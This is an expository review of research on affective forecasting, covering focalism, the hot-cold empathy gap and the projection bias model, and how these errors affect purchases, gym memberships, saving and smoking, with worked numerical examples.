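If people overrate an event because they think about nothing else, reminding them of other things should moderate their forecasts. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues tested this in *Focalism* (2000) with college football fans in Virginia. Before predicting how they would feel after a game, some fans filled in a "diary" of a future day, estimating how many hours they would spend on activities such as classes, meals and seeing friends.

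In the first study, with 88 fans, those who had filled in the diary expected to think less about the game over the following days and expected a win or a loss to affect their happiness less. Two years later, the researchers questioned other fans on Mondays and Tuesdays and found that they were no happier after a win than after a loss. When asked what they had been thinking about that day, they mentioned the previous Saturday's game in only 3 of 283 answers.

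A further study compared the same 27 fans' predictions with how they later felt. Fans who had not filled in the diary expected to be 1.43 points happier than usual, on a nine-point scale, on the day after a win. After their team won, they were 0.14 points less happy than usual. Fans who had filled in the diary expected a rise of 0.08 and reported a fall of 0.54. The diary seems to have removed most of the error, but with so few fans the improvement could be due to chance. The diary group also started out happier (7.46 compared with 6.71), which left them less room to predict a rise.

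Wilson and colleagues then tested why the diary moderates forecasts. People might expect other activities to take their minds off the event, or expect the day's pleasures and annoyances to cancel out its effect on their mood. The researchers asked students to imagine a collision in space that killed several astronauts. A diary of neutral activities, such as cooking, moderated their forecasts about as much as one that included pleasant and unpleasant activities. This supports the distraction explanation, because neutral activities would do little to lift their mood.

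If forecasts are too extreme, for whatever reason, any exercise that moderates them will make them more accurate, so the diary's success doesn't prove that narrow attention caused the original error. People's predictions about their own thoughts are better evidence. When Wilson and colleagues combined their studies, the drop in how much people expected to think about the event statistically accounted for part of the change in their happiness forecasts.

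Narrow attention also fits Lench and colleagues' finding that people predict how strongly they will feel about an event better than how often they will feel that way. Immune neglect would make people overestimate the strength of a bad feeling too, since someone who has explained away a defeat should mind it less even while thinking about it.

### Attention or adaptation?

People sometimes know that feelings fade but don't use this knowledge unless a question prompts them to think about time. Loewenstein and Schkade describe a study in which Kahneman and Schkade asked people how various features of a new home would affect a couple who had to move there unexpectedly. Some people rated each feature twice, for the first few months and for the third year. Others rated them for only one period, such as the time before the move or the first five years.

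People who rated only one period gave much the same answers whichever period it was. Those who rated two periods expected some effects to fade, such as the thrill of getting away from an obnoxious relative who keeps inviting himself to dinner. But even they expected the effects of most features to change little over three years. Asking about time seems to have helped only when people could easily think of a story about how the feeling would change. Asking about two periods also implies that the answers should differ, so some people may have changed theirs for that reason.

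Research on disability provides the clearest evidence that narrow attention is not the whole explanation. In *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005) had healthy people do defocusing exercises, which draw attention to the parts of life beyond the disability, before estimating how good life with a disability would be. The exercises lowered the estimates, but they should have raised them if people were too gloomy because they thought only about the disability. An exercise about adaptation did raise the estimates.

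Ubel and colleagues' result doesn't rule out the focusing illusion for football games or the weather. A person who lists tomorrow's activities before predicting the effect of a football defeat will see that it affects almost none of them. But someone who imagines having paraplegia and goes through the same list may notice difficulties with the bus, the kitchen and the football pitch that they hadn't considered. The exercise may therefore have made paraplegia seem worse. Wilson and colleagues had warned that their diary exercise might not correct forecasts about events as serious as paralysis.

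People may also be answering a different question from the one a researcher has in mind. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that people judge what it is like to *be* paraplegic by imagining what it is like to *become* paraplegic. The first weeks are probably the worst, when the injury takes up most of a person's attention. Gilbert and colleagues describe a similar error in which people start from their first reaction and adjust too little for the passage of time. Reminding people of the rest of their day wouldn't correct this error, because they would still be imagining a day in the first week.

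Even simulating a disability can reinforce the mistake. *Stumbling in Their Shoes* (Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven, 2015) reports that such simulations highlight the initial difficulties of becoming disabled, which leads people to think that disabled people adapt less well. Someone who spends an hour in a wheelchair experiences a beginner's clumsiness but has no time to acquire the skills of a long-term user.

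People also misjudge which conditions they would adapt to. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study by Greene, Sturm and Evelo (2016) in which respondents generally expected people to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia. The Institute says the opposite is true, because many physical disabilities don't demand constant attention, while depression is often on a person's mind. Reminding people only that feelings fade might improve their forecasts about paraplegia but make them underestimate the harm of depression even more.

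## Why do hunger, pain and desire distort forecasts?

After a huge dinner, people sometimes say they will skip breakfast, then wake up hungry and eat as usual. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, give this as a familiar example of the hot-cold empathy gap, the difficulty of imagining in one visceral state how one will feel and act in another. Neither a mistaken theory of happiness nor inexperience easily explains the error, since everyone knows that hunger comes back and the diner has woken up hungry thousands of times.

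Psychologists call people "hot" when they are hungry, in pain, angry, aroused or craving a drug, and "cold" when they are calm and comfortable. The diner, who is full and underestimates their later hunger, has a cold-to-hot gap. A hungry shopper who buys more food than they will want after supper has a hot-to-cold gap. *Hot-cold empathy gap*, an online introduction to the idea, gives the more serious example of cancer patients who have to choose a treatment right after hearing the diagnosis. Read and van Leeuwen think hot-to-cold forecasts are rarer in daily life, because people spend little time in hot states and seldom plan ahead while in one.

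### Remembering that it hurt

In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) grouped hunger, thirst, pain, sexual desire, moods, emotions and drug cravings as "visceral factors". They feel good or bad in themselves (usually bad), and they change how much a person wants particular things. Someone who is hungry enough wants food more than almost anything else, wants it now rather than tomorrow, and thinks less about other people. Loewenstein argued that people give too little weight to visceral factors they aren't feeling at the moment, whether they are thinking about their own future, their own past or other people.

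Loewenstein and Schkade traced the problem to memory. People can picture a room they once lived in or run a tune through their head, and picturing something activates brain systems also involved in seeing. They can't bring back hunger or pain in the same way. They mostly remember the circumstances, such as the dentist's chair and the sound of the drill. Loewenstein and Schkade cite Elaine Scarry's observation that people rarely describe a pain itself, but instead describe something that might cause it, such as a hammer coming down on the spine, or the damage it suggests, such as a broken arm.

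As this account would predict, the people Morley asked to recall a painful event did not feel the pain again. But people seem to remember enough of a pain to be cautious, because those who had felt the ice water were still wary of it a week later.

### Childbirth, curiosity and craving

Loewenstein and Schkade used the empathy gap to explain why women in Christensen-Szalanski's childbirth study gave up their plans to avoid anaesthesia. On their account, the pain did not seem real to the women until it started. This could be true even of those who had given birth before, if they remembered the earlier labour but could not recall how it felt.

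But a woman can also change her mind after forecasting the pain correctly. She might know how much labour will hurt, want to do without anaesthesia anyway, and find on the day that she can't hold out. Read and van Leeuwen make this point with Ulysses, who knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens and arranged beforehand that he couldn't. His preferences changed, but he had predicted the change, so he had no empathy gap. The childbirth study recorded what women wanted and intended, and we can't tell from their answers whether they forecast the pain wrongly or found their plan hard to keep.

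In an experiment on curiosity, Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto gave people ten geography questions and offered them either the answers or an attractive candy bar. Half the participants chose after seeing only a sample question, before trying the ten. The rest chose after trying all ten, when they were presumably curious about the answers. According to Loewenstein and Schkade, those who chose early were significantly more likely to take the candy bar.

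Someone who chose early may have cared more about chocolate than about what they would want to know a few minutes later. So in a further experiment, the researchers asked some participants to predict what they would choose after trying the questions. These participants underestimated how likely they were to want the answers. Because they were only making a prediction, they had no reason to try to restrain their later selves.

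To study sexual desire, Loewenstein, Nagin and Paternoster randomly assigned male undergraduates to look at arousing or non-arousing photographs. Both groups then imagined a date on which the woman asked them to stop. The aroused men gave substantially higher estimates of how likely they were to behave in a sexually aggressive way. Arousal changed the men's expectations of themselves, but the researchers didn't observe their actual behavior, so we can't tell which group's estimates were more accurate.

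Loewenstein, Louis Giordano and others tested the gap with real choices by 13 heroin addicts who were taking buprenorphine, a substitute for heroin (Jarrett, 2007, *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*). Giordano, Bickel and colleagues (2002) explain the dosing schedule, apparently for the same 13 people, in *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin*. Patients received five days' worth of buprenorphine at once, which held off withdrawal for about four days. By the fifth day they had mild withdrawal symptoms.

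Patients chose between various sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine. They would receive their choice five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They made some of these choices just before a regular dose, while craving it, and others just after. In another part of the study, they chose between money and an extra dose right away.

| Patient's state when choosing | When the extra dose would come | Median value of the dose |
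|---|---|---|
| Craving | In five days | $60 |
| Just treated | In five days | $35 |
| Craving | At once | $75 |

Patients could expect to be craving again in five days, whatever state they were in when they chose. Yet they valued the same future dose at $60 before treatment and $35 after it. Impatience is unlikely to explain the difference, since the money and the dose would both arrive in five days.

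The sample was small, and Giordano and colleagues report that another 13 patients dropped out or had to leave because they failed to stay off opioids. Those who left were similar to those who stayed in age, years of dependence and daily heroin use, but they may have had stronger cravings.

Giordano and colleagues also asked patients to choose between hypothetical rewards, such as a sum of money now and a larger sum in a year. Patients in withdrawal were more impatient for both heroin and money. Loewenstein had expected that hunger would not make people more impatient for money they couldn't spend on food. The result doesn't contradict him, because people can spend money on heroin.

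### A formula for projection bias

If people ignored their future states entirely, a full diner would expect never to be hungry again. Most people do better than that. They foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change, an error that Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call projection bias. They define a basic version, simple projection bias, as

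ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person will consume or live through, such as a meal, a holiday or an illness. The state they will be in at the time is s, and the state they are in now is s′. A state can be anything that affects tastes, including hunger, addiction, or how used someone is to kidney dialysis. The true utility of c is u(c, s) in the future state and would be u(c, s′) in the present state. The person's prediction of u(c, s), written ũ(c, s | s′), is a weighted average of these two utilities.

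The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and measures the strength of the bias. A person predicts their future utility correctly if α is 0 and expects their future tastes to be the same as their present ones if α is 1.

Take the traveller who is choosing an August holiday in a cold flat in January, and suppose α is 0.4. The utilities are invented.

| Holiday | Utility with January's tastes | Utility with August's tastes | Predicted utility |
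|---|---|---|---|
| Hot south | 9 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Cool north | 3 | 7 | 5.4 |

The traveller knows that heat will appeal less in August, so they lower the south's rating from 9 to 6, but the correct figure is 4. They also raise the north's rating by too little, and therefore book the south, which they will enjoy less. With these numbers, they choose wrongly whenever α is more than one third. With a weaker bias, they would still misjudge both holidays but would book the north.

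Subtracting the true utility from the prediction gives the forecast error:

ũ(c, s | s′) − u(c, s) = α [u(c, s′) − u(c, s)]

The error is a fixed fraction, α, of the change in taste, so there is no error if tastes don't change. People overestimate how much they will enjoy something if they will come to like it less, and underestimate it if they will come to like it more. The same formula can describe a lottery player who underestimates how much they would get used to being rich and a patient who, just after a dose, undervalues the next one.

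Loewenstein and colleagues write that virtually all the evidence they know of fits projection bias. The one possible exception they name is traffic noise, which people wrongly expect to get used to. But Kahneman and Snell's yogurt study doesn't fit either. Participants expected to like plain yogurt less but came to like it more, so their forecast was lower than both their present and future liking. No weight α between 0 and 1 can produce that forecast, because a weighted average of two values always lies between them.

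### Snacks for next week

Read and van Leeuwen tested both directions of the empathy gap in their main experiment. They visited 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, a hospital and shops, and offered each a choice of free snack, to be delivered in a week. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas. The unhealthy ones were crisps, Mars bars, Snickers bars and borrelnoten (Dutch coated nuts).

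The researchers approached some people late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and others right after lunch. They also told each person whether the snack would arrive late in the afternoon or right after lunch. Each of the four groups had 50 people, and the table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

| | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when sated |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
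| Sated when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, since those who expected to be hungry chose unhealthy snacks more often. But their present hunger also influenced the choice, even though it would pass long before they ate the snack.

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest taking the people who chose and ate in the same state as a guide to true preferences. On that reading, 78% of people want an unhealthy snack when they are hungry and 26% when they are sated. The other two groups fall in between, as projection bias predicts. If we treat the percentages as if they were utilities, we can work out α for each of those groups:

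hungry now, sated later: 42 = (1 − α) × 26 + α × 78, so α = 16/52 ≈ 0.31

sated now, hungry later: 56 = (1 − α) × 78 + α × 26, so α = 22/52 ≈ 0.42

This calculation only illustrates how the formula works, because the percentages count people, while utility is about how much one person likes a snack. A small α could change many choices if most sated people only slightly prefer an apple to a Mars bar, but very few if they strongly prefer the apple. The percentages are also imprecise. The counts in one of Read and van Leeuwen's tables imply 44% and 54% for the two middle groups, instead of 42% and 56%. Using those figures would make α about 0.35 and 0.46.

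The 78% and 26% figures are also doubtful measures of true preferences. A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again. The counts imply that 83% of all participants then took an unhealthy snack, compared with about half when they chose in advance. Even among those who were sated both times, the share rose from 26% to about 70%. If these final choices show what people wanted, the formula no longer works, because only 42% of hungry participants chose an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be sated, and the final share was higher than that in every group.

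Read and van Leeuwen don't think the empathy gap caused this late switch to crisps and chocolate, since someone who was sated both times could tell from their present appetite what they would want in a week. They compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. The smokers know how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they put off self-control until later. To isolate the effect of hunger on the forecast, Read and van Leeuwen therefore compared only the choices people made in advance.

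The researchers also inferred hunger from the time of day instead of asking about it. People are often tired as well as hungry at five o'clock, so tiredness may have contributed to the difference.

### The price of a mug

Ownership can also count as a state, because owning something can change how much a person values it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) in which some people received a coffee mug and named a price for selling it. Others named a price for buying one. The sellers asked for $6.37 on average, and the buyers offered $1.85. Each side then guessed the other's price and earned a reward for accuracy. Sellers guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that sellers would ask $4.39.

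Sellers knew that buyers would value the mug less, and buyers knew that sellers would value it more, but both underestimated the difference. The same calculation as for the snacks gives 0.46 for the sellers and 0.44 for the buyers.

These people were predicting what others would do, whereas the formula is about predicting one's own tastes. In an earlier draft of the paper, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) report follow-up experiments showing that the error came from people misjudging the price they themselves would set. The students in Loewenstein and Adler's experiments made that mistake directly when they underestimated what they would ask for a mug once they had it.

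The draft also shows how projection bias could itself widen the gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose a mug is worth μ to its owner in each of two periods. Getting it brings an extra pleasure G, and giving it up brings a pain L, which is larger than G. Both feelings last only for the first period, because people get used to having the mug or not having it. With correct forecasts, a buyer would pay up to 2μ + G, and a seller would accept no less than 2μ + L. With projection bias, both expect a fraction α of the feeling to continue into the second period, so

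highest buying price = 2μ + (1 + α)G

lowest selling price = 2μ + (1 + α)L

The difference between the two prices is (1 + α)(L − G), which grows with α. In this model, people ask a high price for a mug partly because giving it up really would hurt and partly because they don't foresee how soon they would stop minding. The prices used to calculate 0.46 and 0.44 may therefore already contain forecast errors, which is another reason not to treat those figures as measurements of α.

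### The limits of the model

Loewenstein and colleagues chose the formula because it was simple enough for their economic analysis, and they call it too restrictive to serve as a general definition. It uses one α for every kind of state, so someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine would have to be equally bad at predicting the tastes they would have if thirsty and the tastes they would have if addicted. α also can't vary with the person's present state, so the formula can't describe someone who predicts hunger well when sated but predicts satiety badly when hungry.

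The 2002 draft offers two looser versions of the model. One gives each kind of state its own α, but it works only if the states affect utility separately. It would fail if, for example, being thirsty made a hungry person want crisps less. The other drops the weighted average and requires only that predictions lie between present and future tastes and become less accurate as those tastes move further apart. Loewenstein and colleagues thought it natural to require that accuracy fall in this way, but knew of no evidence that directly supported it.

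In the model, people don't know they are making the error, though real people sometimes do, as when someone makes it a rule never to shop for food while hungry. Loewenstein and colleagues accept that a model in which people know about their bias might describe some behaviour better. They also assume that people correctly foresee which state they will be in and misjudge only how it will affect their tastes. But someone who plans to skip breakfast may not foresee being hungry at all. Loewenstein and colleagues say this would make little difference to the model's results.

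The model doesn't specify how tastes change, either, so a researcher has to find that out separately before using the formula to predict an error. A single choice can't reveal the bias, because someone who misjudges what they'll want in August can still consistently choose what they expect to enjoy most. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest comparing groups who choose under different circumstances for the same future date, as Read and van Leeuwen did, or comparing people's plans with what they later do.

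### Is the gap equally wide in both directions?

Read and van Leeuwen suggested reasons why it might be harder to predict a hot state from a calm one, or the reverse. Many hot states are rare, so a calm person may have given them little thought, while everyone knows what being calm is like. But a hot person may be too absorbed in their present needs to think about later ones. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, present hunger raised the share of unhealthy choices by 16 percentage points among people who expected to be sated and by 22 points among people who expected to be hungry. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the two gaps were about equal. But with only 50 people in each group, the results are also compatible with a difference of 20 points in either direction.

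The mug experiment gave a similar result, although owning a mug is not really a hot state. On average, sellers guessed $2.08 too high and buyers guessed $1.98 too low.

Most of the other experiments tested only one direction. The heroin patients and the people answering geography questions were all choosing or predicting for a hot state. So were the smokers in an experiment by Sayette and colleagues (2008), described in *Hot-cold empathy gap*. Some were craving a cigarette when they made predictions about a later session in which they would be craving one, and others were not. Such a comparison can reveal a cold-to-hot gap, but not whether people who are craving can predict how they will feel when they are comfortable.

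*Visceral Drives in Retrospect* reports experiments on how people explain past behaviour. People in a hot state, such as fatigue, attributed the behaviour mainly to visceral influences. People in a cold state underestimated those influences and attributed it mainly to other causes. The bias appeared whether people were explaining their own behaviour or someone else's, and it was difficult to overcome. The experiments support Loewenstein's claim that people also misjudge visceral factors in their own past and in other people. Because the experiments tested explanations, they don't show how inaccurate people's forecasts of their own feelings are.

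These studies repeat the general finding with different states and methods, which makes it less likely that the result depends on something specific to snacks or mugs. They are much less useful for measuring the size of the bias. For example, we can't calculate α from the heroin patients' choices, because nobody asked what an extra dose would be worth to a patient who was comfortable when it arrived. If we assume that $60 is the correct value of a dose during craving and that a comfortable patient would pay nothing for one, α would be 0.42. It would be higher if a comfortable patient would pay something.

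## How do wrong forecasts lead to bad purchases, plans and habits?

Projection bias can make people overestimate or underestimate how much they will enjoy a purchase. A camper who sees a tent on the first warm day of spring overestimates how much they will enjoy owning it, and one who sees it in the rain underestimates. Loewenstein and colleagues showed that when people have many chances to buy something and few to undo the purchase, these errors lead them to buy too much rather than cancelling out. They also used their formula to explain why people save less than they planned, and why some start smoking fully intending to quit.

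### Buying on a good day

Suppose a tent lasts D days and is worth m to its owner on an average day, though on any particular day its value depends on the weather and the owner's mood. The price, P, stands for the value of whatever else the money could have bought. To keep things simple, the camper can't use the tent on the day they buy it, and a day's enjoyment counts the same whenever it comes. Then

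true net value = Dm − P

The value of the tent on the day the camper is in the shop, m₁, should make no difference, because they will own it on good and bad days alike. With projection bias, however, they expect each future day to be worth (1 − α)m + αm₁. Adding up the D days and subtracting the price gives

perceived net value = Dm − P + αD(m₁ − m)

The last term is the error. Suppose a camper with an α of 0.4 is considering a tent that costs 120, lasts 100 days and is worth 1 on an average day. The tent provides 100 units of value, so buying it would be a loss of 20. On a fine day when the tent seems worth 2, the error is 0.4 × 100 × (2 − 1) = 40, which makes the loss of 20 look like a gain of 20.

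The camper will buy on any day when the tent is worth at least 1.5, because the error then reaches 20 and offsets the loss. If one day in ten is that good, a camper who visits the shop once has a 10% chance of making the mistake. But a camper who leaves without the tent can come back, and the chance of having bought it after n visits is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after ten visits and about 96% after thirty.

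When the tent is worth buying, more visits instead make a mistake less likely. At a price of 80, the camper would gain 20 by buying the tent, and leaves without it only on days when it is worth less than 0.5. If one day in ten is that bad, the chance of a mistake on a single visit is again 10%. But the camper ends up without the tent only if every visit falls on such a day, and the chance of that is one in a thousand after three visits. Repeated visits therefore lead nearly everyone who should buy the tent to do so, along with many people who shouldn't.

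Few people would visit a camping shop thirty times, though an online shopper could easily look at the same tent that often. The result also depends on the camper learning nothing from earlier visits. A real camper who had not wanted the tent on nine dull days might distrust their enthusiasm on the tenth. And if the weather stayed the same for weeks, thirty visits would give far fewer than thirty separate chances to make the mistake.

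Some goods please people less as the novelty wears off. In their 2002 draft, Loewenstein and colleagues showed that projection bias makes people buy too much of these goods, even on an ordinary day. Suppose the tent's value falls by 1% a day from a starting value of 1. Its true value over 100 days is about 63. A camper with an α of 0.4 would put it at 78, because they expect too much of the first day's pleasure to last. People make the opposite error with things they slowly grow to like, such as an instrument that is hard to play at first. They tend to buy too few of these, which gives sellers a reason to offer free trials.

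Sellers can also profit from enthusiasm that won't last. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that sales hype, mood music and one-click shopping partly serve this purpose, and that cooling-off periods for some purchases may reduce the harm to buyers. They expect the same bias to affect decisions that are much harder to undo than buying a tent, such as proposing marriage.

### Why people keep what they buy

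Being able to return the tent may not protect the camper from a bad purchase, because owning a thing makes people value it more than they expect, as the mug experiments showed. A camper who takes the tent home thinking they can always send it back may find after a week that they don't want to part with it. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that this makes money-back guarantees cheaper for shops to offer.

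The same attachment can prevent sales that would benefit both sides. The 2002 draft describes an experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein in which mug owners privately set the lowest price they would accept. Other participants acted as buyers' agents, each with $10 to make one offer to one owner. The agent kept whatever was left if the offer was high enough, but otherwise had to return the whole $10. Agents therefore had good reason to judge the owners' prices correctly, but they offered too little and earned less than they could have. When the researchers asked them to explain the high prices, the agents blamed greed and rejected explanations based on attachment.

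The draft also works out what would happen in a second-hand market where all the buyers and sellers have projection bias. As in the model of the mug, getting the object brings a brief pleasure G, and giving it up brings a brief pain L, which is larger. If people's underlying valuations are spread evenly between 0 and M in each of two periods, then

price = M + (1 + α)(L + G)/2

share of owners who sell = 1/2 − (1 + α)(L − G)/(4M)

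With M = 10, G = 1 and L = 3, correct forecasts give a price of 12, at which 45% of owners sell. An α of 0.5 raises the price to 13, because buyers and owners both overvalue the object, and lowers the share of owners who sell to 42.5%. This drop in sales is small, but it would be larger if losses hurt much more than gains please.

### Paying for a gym and not going

Someone who feels briefly enthusiastic about exercise may buy a year of health club visits. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study by Della Vigna and Malmendier (2002), who followed members of three New England clubs. Members on a flat monthly fee paid $17 a visit and those on a flat yearly fee paid $15, although the clubs also offered single visits for $10. If the monthly fee were $68, for example, a member paying $17 a visit would be going four times a month, but would need to go seven times to pay less than $10 a visit.

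DellaVigna and Malmendier attribute this to weak self-control that members only partly foresee. Many economists describe weak self-control as hyperbolic discounting, which means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. On Monday, a member thinks Thursday's workout will be worth the effort, but when Thursday comes, the effort is immediate and the benefit is still to come, so they stay home. Members who don't expect this buy more visits than they will use, and those who do expect it might choose a flat fee to encourage themselves to go.

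Projection bias is another explanation for why people go to the gym less often than they expected when they joined. Someone who signs up while keen on exercise expects to stay keen, and goes less often once the feeling fades. They may have lost interest in going rather than lacked the willpower to go.

We can't tell from the prices alone which explanation is right. Members were also slow to cancel contracts they had stopped using, and Loewenstein and colleagues accept that this fits weak self-control better. Someone who has lost enthusiasm has no reason to keep paying, but a procrastinator may keep putting off cancelling.

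People may also dislike paying each time they use something. In the 2002 draft, Loewenstein and colleagues mention a study of telephone customers by Kridel, Lehman and Weisman (1993). About 65% of those who chose a flat rate would have saved money by paying per call, while only 10% of those who paid per call would have saved with a flat rate. Neither projection bias nor weak self-control seems a likely reason, since few people sign up for a telephone line when they are unusually eager to make calls. If the same dislike leads people to choose flat gym fees, part of the extra $5 to $7 a visit may not be a forecasting error.

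### Coats, convertibles and air conditioners

Weather helps distinguish projection bias from weak self-control, because a cold day makes people want a coat without obviously affecting their patience. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied catalogue orders for cold-weather items. They estimated that customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day they ordered it.

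The returns matter more than the orders because people might sensibly order more coats in a cold spell when they notice the old one has worn out, but they would then have no reason to send more of the new ones back. Weak self-control doesn't explain the pattern well either. An impulsive customer may buy too many clothes, but would do so in mild weather too, and a coat that arrives later gives no relief from today's cold.

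The effect is small. If customers normally returned 15% of items, a rise of 3.95 percent would bring the share to about 15.6%. But returns probably understate the number of mistakes, since some people don't bother to send back a coat they regret buying. The comparison also assumes that cold days don't attract customers who would return more items anyway.

Conlin and colleagues studied a fairly cheap purchase that customers could reverse, while Busse and colleagues looked for the same error in two of the largest purchases most people make. An early version of the Busse study, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, used data on more than forty million vehicle transactions and four million house purchases. The weather at the time of purchase strongly influenced whether people bought a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car. A swimming pool or central air conditioning added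 more to the price of a house when the buyer agreed to the purchase in summer than in winter.

A car buyer will drive the car through several summers and winters, so the weather on one day is almost no guide to how useful a folding roof will be. Impatience could still play some part, because the buyer of a convertible can drive it home in the sun that afternoon. It is a less likely explanation for houses with pools, since buyers usually have to wait to move in. But a buyer who agrees to a purchase in June, unlike one who agrees in November, may still get some use out of the pool that year.

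The published version, *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015), finds that none of the several rational explanations it considers can fully account for the results. It identifies two psychological explanations that fit, projection bias and salience, which is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever stands out. A buyer with projection bias overestimates how much they will enjoy the open roof next year. Salience could make a buyer choose the same car because the sunshine draws their attention to the roof and away from the cramped back seat. Researchers can't distinguish these buyers from sales figures, but they could make some progress by asking buyers on sunny and cloudy days how much they expect to enjoy each feature, and then asking them again a year later.

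A newer study, *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables*, also tracked how people searched before they bought. People bought more air conditioners on hot days and fewer clothes dryers on hot, windy days, when washing dries well outside. The weather did not affect sales of appliances that are equally useful in any weather, so it is unlikely that hot days simply bring in more shoppers.

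People who looked for an air conditioner in hot weather compared fewer products, and their searches and purchases shifted towards less efficient units. They may therefore pay higher electricity bills for years. But someone who is too hot to sleep also has a good reason to buy today instead of spending a week comparing products. The study is therefore weaker evidence of projection bias, and it uses models of memory and attention to explain the pattern. The dryer purchases are harder to explain by urgency, though a household that can dry its washing outside this week loses nothing by waiting to buy a dryer.

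These studies are good evidence that passing weather influences purchases that will last for years. They are weaker evidence about α, because a person's state on the day affects what they notice and remember as well as what they expect to feel, and any of these could lead them to buy the same car.

### Getting used to spending

A taste can also change because of what a person consumes. Someone who moves from a shared room to a flat of their own is delighted at first, then takes the flat for granted and would hate to go back. Economists call this habit formation. In the version that Loewenstein and colleagues use, the utility of spending c is

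v(c − s)

where s is the level of spending the person is used to. Each extra unit of spending raises v, but by less than the one before. What people are used to then moves towards what they spend:

next period's s = (1 − γ)s + γc

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the speed at which they get used to it. Spending more today therefore does two things. It makes any given amount of spending less satisfying tomorrow, and it makes each extra unit matter more tomorrow. Both are reasons to start low and let spending rise.

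Take a person with 120 to spend over two periods, who starts with no habit (s = 0) and gets fully used to each level of spending by the next period (γ = 1). If v is the natural logarithm, the best plan maximises

ln c₁ + ln(c₂ − c₁), with c₁ + c₂ = 120

Replacing c₂ with 120 − c₁ turns the second term into ln(120 − 2c₁). An extra unit spent in the first period then adds 1/c₁ to utility and subtracts 2/(120 − 2c₁). These amounts are equal when c₁ is 30, so the person should spend 30 in the first period and 90 in the second.

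With projection bias, they underestimate how used to spending they will be. If α is 0.5, they maximise

ln c₁ + 0.5 ln(c₂ − c₁) + 0.5 ln c₂

The last term comes from their present state, in which they are used to nothing. They would spend about 37 in the first period and 83 in the second. If α were 1, they would spend 60 in each period and be surprised to get no satisfaction from the second 60, because they would already be used to spending that much.

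Spending 37 instead of 30 gives the person about as much utility as the best plan would on a budget of 117, so the mistake is equivalent to losing less than 3% of their budget. Small departures from the best plan usually do little harm in models of this kind, because near the best plan the gains and losses from moving a unit of spending almost balance.

The bias can do further damage when the person reconsiders their plan. With three periods and a budget of 180, and everything else unchanged, the figures are:

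| | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 20 | 50 | 110 |
| Plan made at the start, with α = 0.5 | 28 | 54 | 98 |
| What the person does after reconsidering in the second period | 28 | 57 | 95 |

By the second period, the person has got used to spending 28. They now feel the need to spend more, which they had only partly foreseen, so they spend 57 instead of the 54 they had planned. They have saved less than they meant to, even though their income and prices are what they expected.

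These results hold for people who start with modest habits. Someone with expensive habits might do best to cut back early so that those habits weaken. Projection bias could then make them spend too little at first, because they underestimate how much easier it will become to live on less.

### Saving, giving and retiring later

Many households save less than they planned, and economists usually blame weak self-control. Loewenstein and colleagues think projection bias may also contribute, and they suggest a way to tell the two apart. Weak self-control should make people save less than they planned whether they are getting richer or poorer. Projection bias should have this effect only when they are getting richer. People whose wealth is falling don't fully foresee that they will get used to spending less, so they should end up saving more than they planned.

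A student may sincerely intend to give a tenth of a future salary to charity, expecting to have plenty left over. Once the salary comes, they get used to a better flat and better food, and the money no longer feels spare. Loewenstein and colleagues add that poor people may judge the rich harshly for giving so little because they wrongly imagine they would give more themselves.

A person who keeps wanting more may also keep working. The 2002 draft gives an extreme example of someone with an α of 1 who has 60 years to live, earns $1,000 for each year worked, and enjoys leisure. In the first year, they plan to work for 27 years and spend $450 a year. By the second year, they are used to $450, so they plan to work for 29 years and spend $484 a year. In the third year, they plan to work for 30 years and spend $501 a year. They keep revising the plan and never retire.

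Few people behave like this, and Loewenstein and colleagues warn against relying too much on the example, which assumes that people get used to money but not to leisure. If people also came to need long holidays once they had them, the bias could make them work less than planned. Some evidence also suggests that people predict their retirement dates fairly accurately, although this may be because so many retire at a customary age.

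The evidence for habit formation is mixed. Dynan (2000) found none in records of household food spending. Loewenstein and colleagues reply that people might form habits without allowing for them in their plans, in which case their spending would not rise over time as the standard theory predicts. This possibility makes the theory harder to test, because people without habits would also show no sign of them in the records. It is more useful to look at whether people break their spending plans, especially people who are getting poorer.

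People may also misjudge purchases that change whom they compare themselves with. For example, someone living in a block of flats might buy a small house in a rich neighbourhood partly because it would impress their current neighbours. After the move, they would compare the house with the larger ones next door.

### Smokers who plan to stop

Smoking is a habit in the same technical sense, since each cigarette makes later ones matter more and life without them worse. Loewenstein and colleagues use the example of a stressed student who starts smoking at university and plans to stop after graduating. The student may underestimate how strongly they will crave cigarettes, and how much smoking will damage their health and the rest of their life.

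Overlooking the harm of smoking or misjudging the craving can lead someone to start when they shouldn't, but only misjudging the craving can make them break their plan to stop. In the 2002 draft, Loewenstein and colleagues prove that simple projection bias leaves plans unchanged as long as a person's state doesn't affect how much better one option is than another. A student who overlooked the harm but foresaw the craving correctly would still stop on graduation day as planned, but in worse health than they expected.

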